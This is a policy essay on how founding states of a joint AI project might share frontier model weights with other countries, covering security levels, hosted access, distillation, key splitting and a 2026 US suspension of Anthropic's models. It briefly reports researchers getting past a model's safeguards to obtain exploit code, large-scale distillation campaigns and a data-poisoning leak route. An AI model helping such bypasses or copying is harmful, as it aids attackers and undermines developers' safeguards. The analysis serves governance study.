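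Physical limits on moving data should last longer than many other defences, because better hacking can't reverse a data diode or push a terabyte through a slow cable in an hour. Ordinary business software is likely to weaken much faster, because AI agents can search it for flaws day and night. A state starting now should spend first on physical limits and on keeping its systems simple.

Defenders can use AI too, but Nevo expects them to adopt it more slowly than attackers because they have to evaluate new tools and get them approved. A joint project could reduce that delay by giving entrants early hosted access to its best models for checking their own code, which would help them qualify for custody.

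### Prospects for four kinds of entrant

A **close ally with strong services** has the best chance. France, which is not among MacAskill's nine founders, is one example. Such an ally could plausibly reach SL4 within a few years and might build an SL5 inference centre soon after the founders do. A centre for developing models would take longer. The Task Force began in March 2025 and has given itself roughly three to five years. If an ally started in early 2027 and took as long, it would be ready between 2030 and 2032. It might save time by copying the founders' designs, but it would have to wait for the same chips.

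A **rich state with weak security services**, such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, can buy land, power, contractors and a well-shielded hall, but not years of experience in catching spies. In the Emirates, most of the population is foreign, so vetters have to rely on records from many other countries. Iranian drones are a further risk for the whole Gulf. Such a state might meet the technical requirements for SL4 around the end of the decade. Its claim to stop OC4 attackers would remain weak until it had a record in vetting and counter-intelligence that outsiders could examine, and SL5 is further off.

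A **small state** could run one inference centre with a few dozen custodians, so its weak point is more likely to be counter-intelligence than staffing. Even a good counter-intelligence service has few people to watch the hostile services operating in the country. The state could reach SL4 with help from allies and by sharing the cost of a centre with its neighbours. SL5 would be realistic only if larger partners supplied most of the intelligence and testing, and the state would then depend on them for the security of its own site.

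A **rival power** such as China may have security services capable of guarding an SL5 site. China is short of advanced chips, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times its computing power, but a single inference centre needs only a small share of a country's computing power. China could conceivably pass the whole test. The founders would still have reason to refuse, because China is one of the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, and they would object to what its government might do with the weights.

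## Would it be safer to give members use of the model but not its weights?

A state could pass the security test at SL5 and then use the model in ways the founders never agreed to. RAND's levels grade how well a site protects the weights from theft, so they don't cover misuse by a state that holds the weights lawfully. The founders could avoid this by keeping the weights and letting members use the model remotely, but every member would then depend on whoever held the weights.

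### What a lawful holder can do

A custodian's engineers can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The armed forces can use it to look for flaws in an enemy's networks. The government can pass a copy to an ally or a favoured company.

A rule that two people must approve any copying stops one disloyal employee, but not a minister who gives the same order to both.

A higher security level helps little here. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a custodian faces a 2% yearly risk of theft and a separate 5% risk that its own government misuses the weights. The combined risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9%. If better security cuts the risk of theft to 0.1%, the combined risk falls only to 5.1%.

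The founders could ban misuse in a treaty, but they would struggle to detect it, especially at an isolated SL5 site. Under the draft treaty in MacAskill's Forethought proposal, a model is secure only if nobody could realistically alter it into an unsafe one. Taken literally, that standard rules out giving anyone full custody of the weights, because a custodian can alter them.

A founder that hosts the model can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. But the founders lawfully hold the weights themselves, so no host can check their use in the same way. Remote access reduces the number of governments that could misuse the weights but gives more power to those that still hold them. MacAskill has this worry about the United States, which might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI.

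### Research ideas need their own protection

A state that never obtains the weights may still learn how to build a comparable model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways someone could obtain an AI company's research ideas. They took 38 of these from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six, which include questioning former employees, getting researchers to reveal secrets in casual conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. An attacker might also tamper with training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned.

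The twenty experts who contributed to the study judged several of the attacks feasible even for amateurs, including those that exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. A spy needs hours or months to move terabytes of weights, but can memorize an important idea and leave with it.

The study therefore sets out five separate security levels for ideas, ISL1 to ISL5, in addition to a suitable level for the weights. A company could choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its ideas if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights. The main defence is to divide the research so that few people know all of it. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, and staff might live on site.

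A stolen method for building models can be worth more than a single stolen model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A thief who learns such a method can use it in every later model, but only with enough chips and capable engineers. A stolen method is therefore less useful than stolen weights to a small state, but possibly more useful to a large one.

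Remote users see only the model's answers, from which they can infer some of its design. A custodian gets the weights and probably also the software that runs them efficiently, which may contain further secrets. Remote access is clearly safer in this respect, but it doesn't prevent leaks through the people who work on the project. MacAskill lists access to other countries' researchers among the advantages for the United States, and those researchers may eventually go home. If a project withheld its weights from a state but employed that state's scientists, they might take back secrets more valuable than the weights.

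### Copying a model through its answers

Remote users can also train an imitation of the model through distillation, which means collecting its answers to many questions and training a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the company claimed in a June letter to two US senators that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

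Over those 45 days, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy office worker might have. A host that looked only at individual accounts could easily miss the activity.

In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the companies. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese firms and describes distillation as the core of the firms' strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They say the firms bought access through a grey market of resellers that hid where the requests came from, and that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

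China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The advisory says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they give would still be too early.

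The accusations come from the companies that lost business and from their government, which may have relied partly on the companies' data, but they are specific enough to make large-scale copying likely. It is harder to judge how much the copying contributed to DeepSeek's success. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute that success at least partly to innovations in method, and count distillation as only one of them.

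For a joint project, limiting outgoing data helps protect the weights but does almost nothing to prevent distillation. A link so slow that it would need 185 days to send two terabytes of weights can still carry about 2.7 billion tokens of answers a day. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the link could carry all the answers in under 11 days.

Request volume wouldn't reveal that a member state was copying the model either. If 100,000 of its officials each sent the model 20 requests per working day, they would pass 28.8 million requests in about three weeks. The state could store the answers and train a model on them later. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of legitimate users' conversations, so even the answers an honest member receives might end up in a rival's training data.

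An imitation is usually weaker than the original, so distillation harms the founders less than theft of the weights would. But Anthropic says imitations are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The founders would therefore have reason to withhold the model's most dangerous abilities from remote users as well.

Some countermeasures against copying would worry an honest member. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say a company can switch suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. If a founder did this to a member by mistake or for political reasons, the member's officials might rely on bad answers for months.

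The member could check for a downgrade by regularly asking the model a secret set of test questions. Suppose the real model gets 80% of 400 questions right and the weaker one 70%. Chance would typically move the real model's score by only about two points, so a drop of ten points would be easy to detect. This works only if the host can't tell the test questions from ordinary ones, and it would not reveal a downgrade in a subject the questions don't cover.

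### Four ways to share a model

The founders could share a model without full custody in several ways, which differ mainly in who can switch it off.

| Arrangement | What the entrant gains | Whom it must trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a model the founders host | The newest model, without having to build a secure site | The host, with its questions and with continued service | The host cuts off or downgrades the service, or the entrant copies the model through its answers |
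| A company-run data centre in the entrant's country | Local computing power, data kept at home, a model adapted to its language | The company and the company's government | The company leaves, or its government blocks a model |
| A sealed centre with founder-held keys | A model on its own soil that can survive a broken connection | The founders who renew the keys and the makers of the equipment | The founders withhold a key, or the entrant breaks the seal |
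| Encrypted weights split among members | A say in when anyone may unlock the model | The other members and whoever runs the unlocked model | Members refuse to unlock it or conspire to do so, or a thief robs the running site |

Querying a hosted model is the cheapest option for the entrant and can start at once. But it gives the entrant the least control, because the host can read its queries unless special hardware prevents this. A defence ministry might not want to send its plans to another state's data centre, even if that state is friendly.

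OpenAI for Countries is the closest existing example of a company-run centre abroad. OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, in coordination with the US government. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, which began in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the first partnership, for a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The company expected to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

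In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) counted 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives by June 2026. About half involved Stargate data centres, and six were only about education. They found that OpenAI sells access to its models but not ownership, so partner countries can't inspect or modify them. They also warn that these countries risk tying themselves to American interests.

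Under the programme's security policy, OpenAI must directly approve everyone who has access to its models. It also reviews each new model before sending it to a site, and may decide that the site is unsuitable for some of its advanced models. A country could therefore pay for a data centre and still not get the newest model. The founders of a joint project might like these terms, but an entrant that had passed a demanding security test would probably expect better ones.

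A company can also lose interest. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in Britain on its own initiative. OpenAI then pulled back from a planned 230-megawatt site in Norway, which Microsoft is taking over, according to w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026). Neither country had broken a security rule. A joint project run by treaty might be harder to leave than a commercial deal, though governments also withdraw from treaties.

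In a sealed centre, the model runs on the entrant's territory, but the equipment can unlock the weights only with a key from the founders. Cloud companies already sell a similar arrangement in which the customer holds the key. Microsoft lets some customers keep the encryption keys to their own data outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time, after which Microsoft can't read the data. A joint project could use both kinds of key, so that the founders controlled the weights and the entrant controlled its own data.

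The founders would have to decide how long each key lasts. If the equipment needs a new key every 30 days, the entrant can keep using the model for up to 30 days after the founders cut it off. But if the entrant's soldiers seize the building, they have up to 30 days to attack chips that are still running the model. A one-day key would let the founders regain control sooner, but a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel could stop the service within a day.

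Some cloud companies also sell data centres that have no connection to their global networks and are run by cleared local staff for defence and intelligence agencies. Buyers want them partly because a foreign supplier can't easily switch them off. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that all of them are as isolated as the sellers claim. They are weak evidence that a sealed centre would work, because they are designed to protect a government's data from outsiders. A sealed centre would have to protect the weights from the host government, and today's commercial chips can't be relied on to do that.

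### Splitting the key among members

MacAskill wants no single state to be able to unlock the weights. If technically feasible, he would encrypt them and give a part to each of the nine founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

Suppose five members want any three of them to be able to unlock the weights. They could encrypt the file with a secret key and then split the key among themselves using a standard method called Shamir's secret sharing.

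In a toy version, the key is 42. A trusted device picks a curve that starts at 42, such as

f(x) = 42 + 3x + 5x²,

and gives each member one point on it. The five shares are f(1) to f(5), which are 50, 68, 96, 134 and 182. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so any three members can work out where it starts. For members 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

key = 3 × 50 − 3 × 68 + 96 = 42.

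Two thieves who rob members 1 and 2 get 50 and 68. They can work out that the key equals the third member's share minus 54, but they can't find the key without that share. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two shares reveal nothing about the key. Even if the thieves also took the encrypted file, they can't read it.

If each member has an independent 2% chance each year of having its share stolen, the chance that thieves get at least three of the five shares in a year is about 0.008%. If all five members held usable copies of the weights instead, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.6%. The members should replace their shares regularly, because otherwise a spy could steal one this year and two more later.

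Splitting the key also lets a group of members block access to the weights. If three of the five are absent or object, the other two can't unlock them. In general, when n members hold shares and any k can unlock the weights, n − k + 1 members can block access. With MacAskill's nine founders and a threshold of six, a thief would need six shares, and four founders could block access.

This conflicts with his voting rules, which let the United States block any release of the weights. If each founder holds one share of the key, six of the other eight could unlock the weights without American consent. Half the project's computing power would also be outside the United States. The founders could design the key to always require the American share, but the United States could then stop the others from ever unlocking the model again.

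The larger problem is that splitting protects the weights only while nobody is using them. The chips need the decrypted weights to answer a question, so the members must first combine their shares and decrypt the file. A model that serves several countries would be in use day and night, and while it is running a thief can ignore the five shares and attack the site that hosts it.

In the example, running the model at one site with a 2% risk lowers the total risk from 9.6% to just over 2%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from using one site instead of five, so the founders would get almost the same benefit from ordinary hosting. Splitting the key is still useful for backups and stored models, and it gives the members control over when a site may start running a model. But once the host has a decrypted copy, it could keep that copy and ignore the other members.

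To guard against a treacherous host, MacAskill proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use to shut down the data centres. He doesn't specify whether one leader could shut down every site or whether several would have to agree. If any one of the nine leaders could do it, and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a shutdown that year would be 16.6%. If several had to agree, a host could use the delay to copy the weights.

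A kill switch also has to work inside a building that the host controls. A government planning to seize the project would try to disconnect the switch first, or move a copy of the weights to machines the switch can't reach. The switch would work best against a host that acted openly or hastily.

### If the host cuts off access

An entrant's strongest objection to hosted access is that the host can end it. A ministry might rebuild its tax office or cyber defences around the model and then lose access in a trade dispute. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came under restrictions in June 2026, two days after the company sent its letter about Alibaba. A custodian could at least keep running the copy it had.

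Hosting is safer for the founders in large part because they can end access. MacAskill relies on this ability to enforce his treaty. Countries that agree not to train frontier models receive cheap but restricted access, and those that break the rules lose that access and all AI-related trade. A guarantee of continued access strong enough to satisfy every entrant would remove this penalty.

Custody also gives limited protection, because a custodian that falls out with the founders keeps its current model but gets no new ones. If open models continue to lag by four months, anyone will be able to download a model as good as the custodian's about four months after its release. A founder that promised six months' notice before ending hosted access could therefore give an entrant most of the same protection, except for models with special abilities that open models take much longer to match.

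The founders would need to back the promise with computing capacity. They could reserve a fixed number of chips for the entrant, so that a host couldn't claim in a crisis that its own users needed them all. They could also place the chips in two countries. If each host had an independent 10% chance of cutting the entrant off, the chance that both would do so is 1%. But two close allies might well act together, which would make that chance higher. A second site would also increase the risk of theft. If each site had a 2% yearly risk, the combined risk would be almost 4%.

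A shared veto would stop one founder from ending access alone. MacAskill's draft already treats whether a non-member is in good standing as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. The host must still be able to act quickly when someone steals a login or starts copying the model. The founders could let the host suspend individual accounts immediately but require a vote before it cuts off a whole state. Even then, the host could break the rule by switching off its machines, so the veto would protect the entrant better if some of the entrant's reserved chips were in another country.

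Cloud companies' pledges to European customers show how limited such promises can be. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe. The companies could still lose, and the researchers take this promise as an admission that American law still reaches those services.

With deposited keys, the entrant would store an encrypted copy of the weights and independent trustees would hold the key. If the founders ended access without the agreed notice or vote, the trustees would release the key, and the entrant could use the weights without the host's cooperation. Splitting the key so that any three of five trustees could release it would protect against one or two corrupt trustees.

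Under this arrangement, the entrant would get full custody of the weights if the founders broke their promise, so its site would have to meet the model's full security level before the founders deposited anything. A small state that chose hosted access because it couldn't build such a site would therefore gain nothing from the arrangement. An entrant that could build one might be tempted to provoke a cut-off that looked unlawful, since it would then get the weights. The founders could reduce that temptation by depositing an older model that could keep essential services running but was no longer valuable enough to justify provoking a dispute.

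## Who decides that a state has passed, and can the pass be withdrawn?

After auditors report on a data centre and inspectors report on the state's vetting, somebody has to decide whether to hand over the weights. The founders could vote, or a technical body could issue a certificate that entitles the state to the weights. Alternatively, the technical body could make a finding, and then the founders could vote.

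### A vote, a certificate or both

MacAskill's draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote and gives the United States a veto. Voting lets the founders consider things no auditor can measure, such as what the entrant's government might do with the model. It also lets a founder refuse for any reason.

This risk depends on the voting rule. Suppose each of nine founders has an independent 5% chance of opposing a sound candidate for reasons unrelated to security. If every founder has a veto, the chance of refusal is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. If it takes four objections to block a candidate, the chance falls below 0.1%. MacAskill's American veto raises it to about 5%, assuming later members don't object.

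A certificate is more predictable, because an entrant knows what it has to build. But it shows only that a state can protect the weights from theft, so a rival such as China could conceivably earn one. No founding state is likely to sign a treaty that obliges it to send weights to any state that passes. Automatic certification is realistic only among states that already accept one another as partners.

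A technical finding followed by a vote works better, provided that the founders can refuse a state that passed but cannot admit one that failed. The EU's rules on classified information lack this restriction, since ambassadors can approve an exceptional release against their security committee's advice. The technical body should publish its result before the vote, so that everyone can see when a refusal is political. To avoid that embarrassment, founders may press the body to fail the state instead, so the body needs its own budget and staff whom no single founder can dismiss.

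### Four models from American industry

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records, and outlined four ways to get AI companies to protect their systems. Each of these approaches has a rough equivalent in relations between states.

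| Model for companies | Who decides | Expected security | Likely compliance | Equivalent between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | A regulator, overseen by a five-member board | High | High | A treaty body with power over every holder |
| Authorisation for federal use | A government office, after an outside audit | Medium | Medium | A temporary pass as the condition for receiving weights |
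| Industry certification | Committees of a consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Founders certify one another |
| Self-regulation | Each company | Low | Low | Each state declares itself secure |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They studied only existing American regimes and lacked the data to say which produced the best security.

Legal enforcement scores highest because the regulator could fine a company or stop it from training models. Nobody could do that to the United States, so this approach loses most of its strength between governments.

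Authorisation for federal use is the most suitable model. A company applies because it wants government contracts, much as an entrant would apply because it wants the weights. The office sets the required level, an accredited assessor tests the company, and the office grants an authorisation that might last two years. During that time the company must report incidents and accept further audits. The weakness is that the process binds only those who apply, and founders lack the entrants' incentive because they already hold the weights. A treaty would have to require founders to go through the same process.

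Electricity companies policed themselves for years under a voluntary regime run by the industry's standards body, and some didn't fully comply. In 2005, Congress gave the body power to penalise them. Founders of a joint project would depend on one another in the same way as companies on a shared grid, but there is no legislature above them that could authorise penalties.

Self-declaration has been the least reliable method. The US Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication, which RAND lists as an SL1 measure. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.

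Even a well-designed regime can fail for lack of staff or legal authority. Mitch and colleagues report that some agencies used cloud services without FedRAMP approval because approvals were delayed. If a joint project's inspectors fell years behind, founders might send weights to a favoured entrant before its inspection. The law behind the chemical-site regime expired in 2023, so inspectors can no longer enforce the regime. A treaty should therefore specify whether existing passes remain valid if the certifying body loses its mandate.

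### Is the test a pretext?

An entrant has reason to suspect that the founders are using security as a pretext for keeping out a commercial rival or an awkward ally. The founders might demand SL5 while still working towards SL4 at their own sites. They might raise the standard after the entrant had spent billions meeting it. Or they might keep the criteria secret, so that nobody could tell whether the entrant had met them.

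Applying the same test to founders answers the charge of double standards only if failing has consequences. A founder that fails would still have its current weights, but the treaty could keep new models from going to its sites until it had fixed those sites. That would be a large concession by the United States, which would host much or all of the computing power in the proposals by Belfield and MacAskill. An entrant could fairly judge the founders' sincerity by whether they accepted this rule.

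Changes to the standard are harder to judge, because the standard has to rise as attackers improve. The project could revise it on a fixed two-year schedule, allow changes in between only after someone demonstrated a new kind of attack, and apply each change to all holders on the same day. A founder that raised the standard out of spite would then have to rebuild its own sites too. This would deter a rich founder less, because it could afford an upgrade that a small state couldn't. A grace period before the small state lost access to new models would reduce the damage.

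American policy provides the strongest case against secret criteria. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which the US government sees certain new models before anyone else, and a classified threshold determines which ones. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can examine models under a published law. RUSI accepts that there are good arguments for tiers of access, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what recourse a state has if it doesn't qualify.

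The founders would lose little by publishing the criteria, since RAND's lists and the draft SL5 standard are already public. They should also give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. The industry consortium that Mitch and colleagues describe would have a neutral panel for disputes between companies and auditors. A similar panel for states could order a fresh inspection or overturn a technical finding. It shouldn't be able to order the delivery of weights, because nobody could reverse a mistaken delivery.

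Some secrecy is still justified. The founders shouldn't publish the weak points of a site, the methods of its testers or the name of an agent who reported a spy in the entrant's vetting office. They can say that the state failed on vetting without revealing how they know. In some national security cases in British courts, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but generally can't discuss it with them. If the appeal panel used such an advocate, an honest entrant might still not learn exactly what it had done wrong, but a founder could no longer just claim to have secret evidence.

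### Eighteen days in June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could end access to a hosted model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. It had also approved Fable 5's release, a person close to the company told Reuters, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

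According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June to suspend both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

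The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the letter required a licence for foreign access "until further notice", threatened criminal and civil penalties, and gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models. The letter seems to have named a general danger without supporting facts, which fits Anthropic's complaint that it contained no specific details.

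Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says its own tests found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

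According to InfoQ (2026), the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that the controls could end. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company had also made promises that went well beyond repairing the flaw, including early government access to some future models and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises built on existing cooperation.

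Reactions abroad focused on dependence. Three days after the order, the Dutch outlet IO+ argued in *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) that the immediate economic damage would be small, because the models were too new for any European company to have built its business on them. But it called the order an unprecedented warning that a foreign government could end a software service with a single order. RUSI expected the cut-off to strengthen demands for home-grown models in Europe and for open-weight models elsewhere. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit that month, without a conclusive result.

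The legal basis was also unclear. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls were designed for things that cross borders, but these models stayed in the United States and foreigners used them over the internet. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

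Nobody outside the administration can be sure whether the security concern was a pretext. Relations with Anthropic had already broken down over its refusal to allow some military uses of its models. But the bypass was real, and the government lifted the controls after the company dealt with it. A published rule on how serious a bypass must be to justify controls would have let outsiders check the decision. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

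A joint project would also need a way to suspend one state's accounts without cutting off everyone else. An emergency suspension could lapse after, say, 14 days unless the founders gave reasons and voted to extend it.

### What withdrawal can reach

If a foreign government had held Fable 5's weights on 12 June, Lutnick's letter would not have stopped its copy from running. Withdrawing a custodian's pass affects only what the founders have not yet supplied.

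| What the founders withhold | Effect on the state | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Future models | It falls behind the frontier | Open models may catch up within months |
| Software updates | Known flaws stay unrepaired | Its copy becomes easier to steal |
| Keys | A sealed copy stops when its key expires | No effect on a copy in full custody |
| Chips | It can't replace or add hardware | Existing chips may last for years |

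The founders should still send security updates to a member they have expelled, because anyone who stole the weights from that state would have the founders' model. They can also ask the state to delete its weights and watch it do so, but they can't prove that it has no other copy.

The threat of losing future models deters a state from selling weights only if it expects enough of those models. Suppose each new model is worth 10 units to a state that holds the current weights, and secretly selling them would bring in 25. If the state expects five more models, it would lose 50 by getting caught, which is more than it would gain from the sale. If it expects only two, it would lose 20 and come out ahead even if the founders were certain to find out. The threat is therefore weakest when the project is about to end or the state's government already plans to leave.

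Expulsion should be rare. Mitch and colleagues found that American regulators seldom use their heaviest penalties and usually give an organisation time to fix a fault. In their model law, they suggest 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones. A custodian can't leave weights exposed to a known security flaw for 30 days, so it should take them offline during the repair. If the founders gave it hosted access in the meantime, the custodian would lose less by reporting its own faults.

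### Probation and the first delivery

Because the founders can't take weights back, they should learn as much as they can about an entrant before the first delivery. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that the entrant is sound, with a 2% yearly risk of theft, and a 20% chance that it is careless, with a yearly risk of 20%. Its average risk is 5.6%. They put it on probation for a year, with inspections that would expose a careless state 70% of the time and never fail a sound one. If it passes, the chance that it is careless falls to about 7% and its average risk falls to 3.3%, which is below the 4.4% pass mark from the earlier invented example.

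Probation is useful because of the inspections, not the waiting itself. During probation, the state could use a hosted model while guarding a dummy file the size of the real weights at its own site. Inspectors could see whether it kept its trained staff, reported incidents promptly and let them in at short notice. They would learn much less about how well the site would withstand a top spy service, because such a service has little reason to steal a dummy file.

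The first real delivery should be a model that offers more than open models do but whose theft the founders could tolerate. A small model with a useful special skill, well below the dangerous thresholds, would be a sensible choice. The founders could send a more capable one after the next scheduled review.

Good behavior during probation is weak evidence of a government's intentions. A government that plans to misuse the best model has a strong incentive to follow the rules with the lesser ones, and an election can replace a trustworthy government soon after its state passes. The founders should therefore vote again before delivering any model much more dangerous than the last, even to a state that has never broken the rules.
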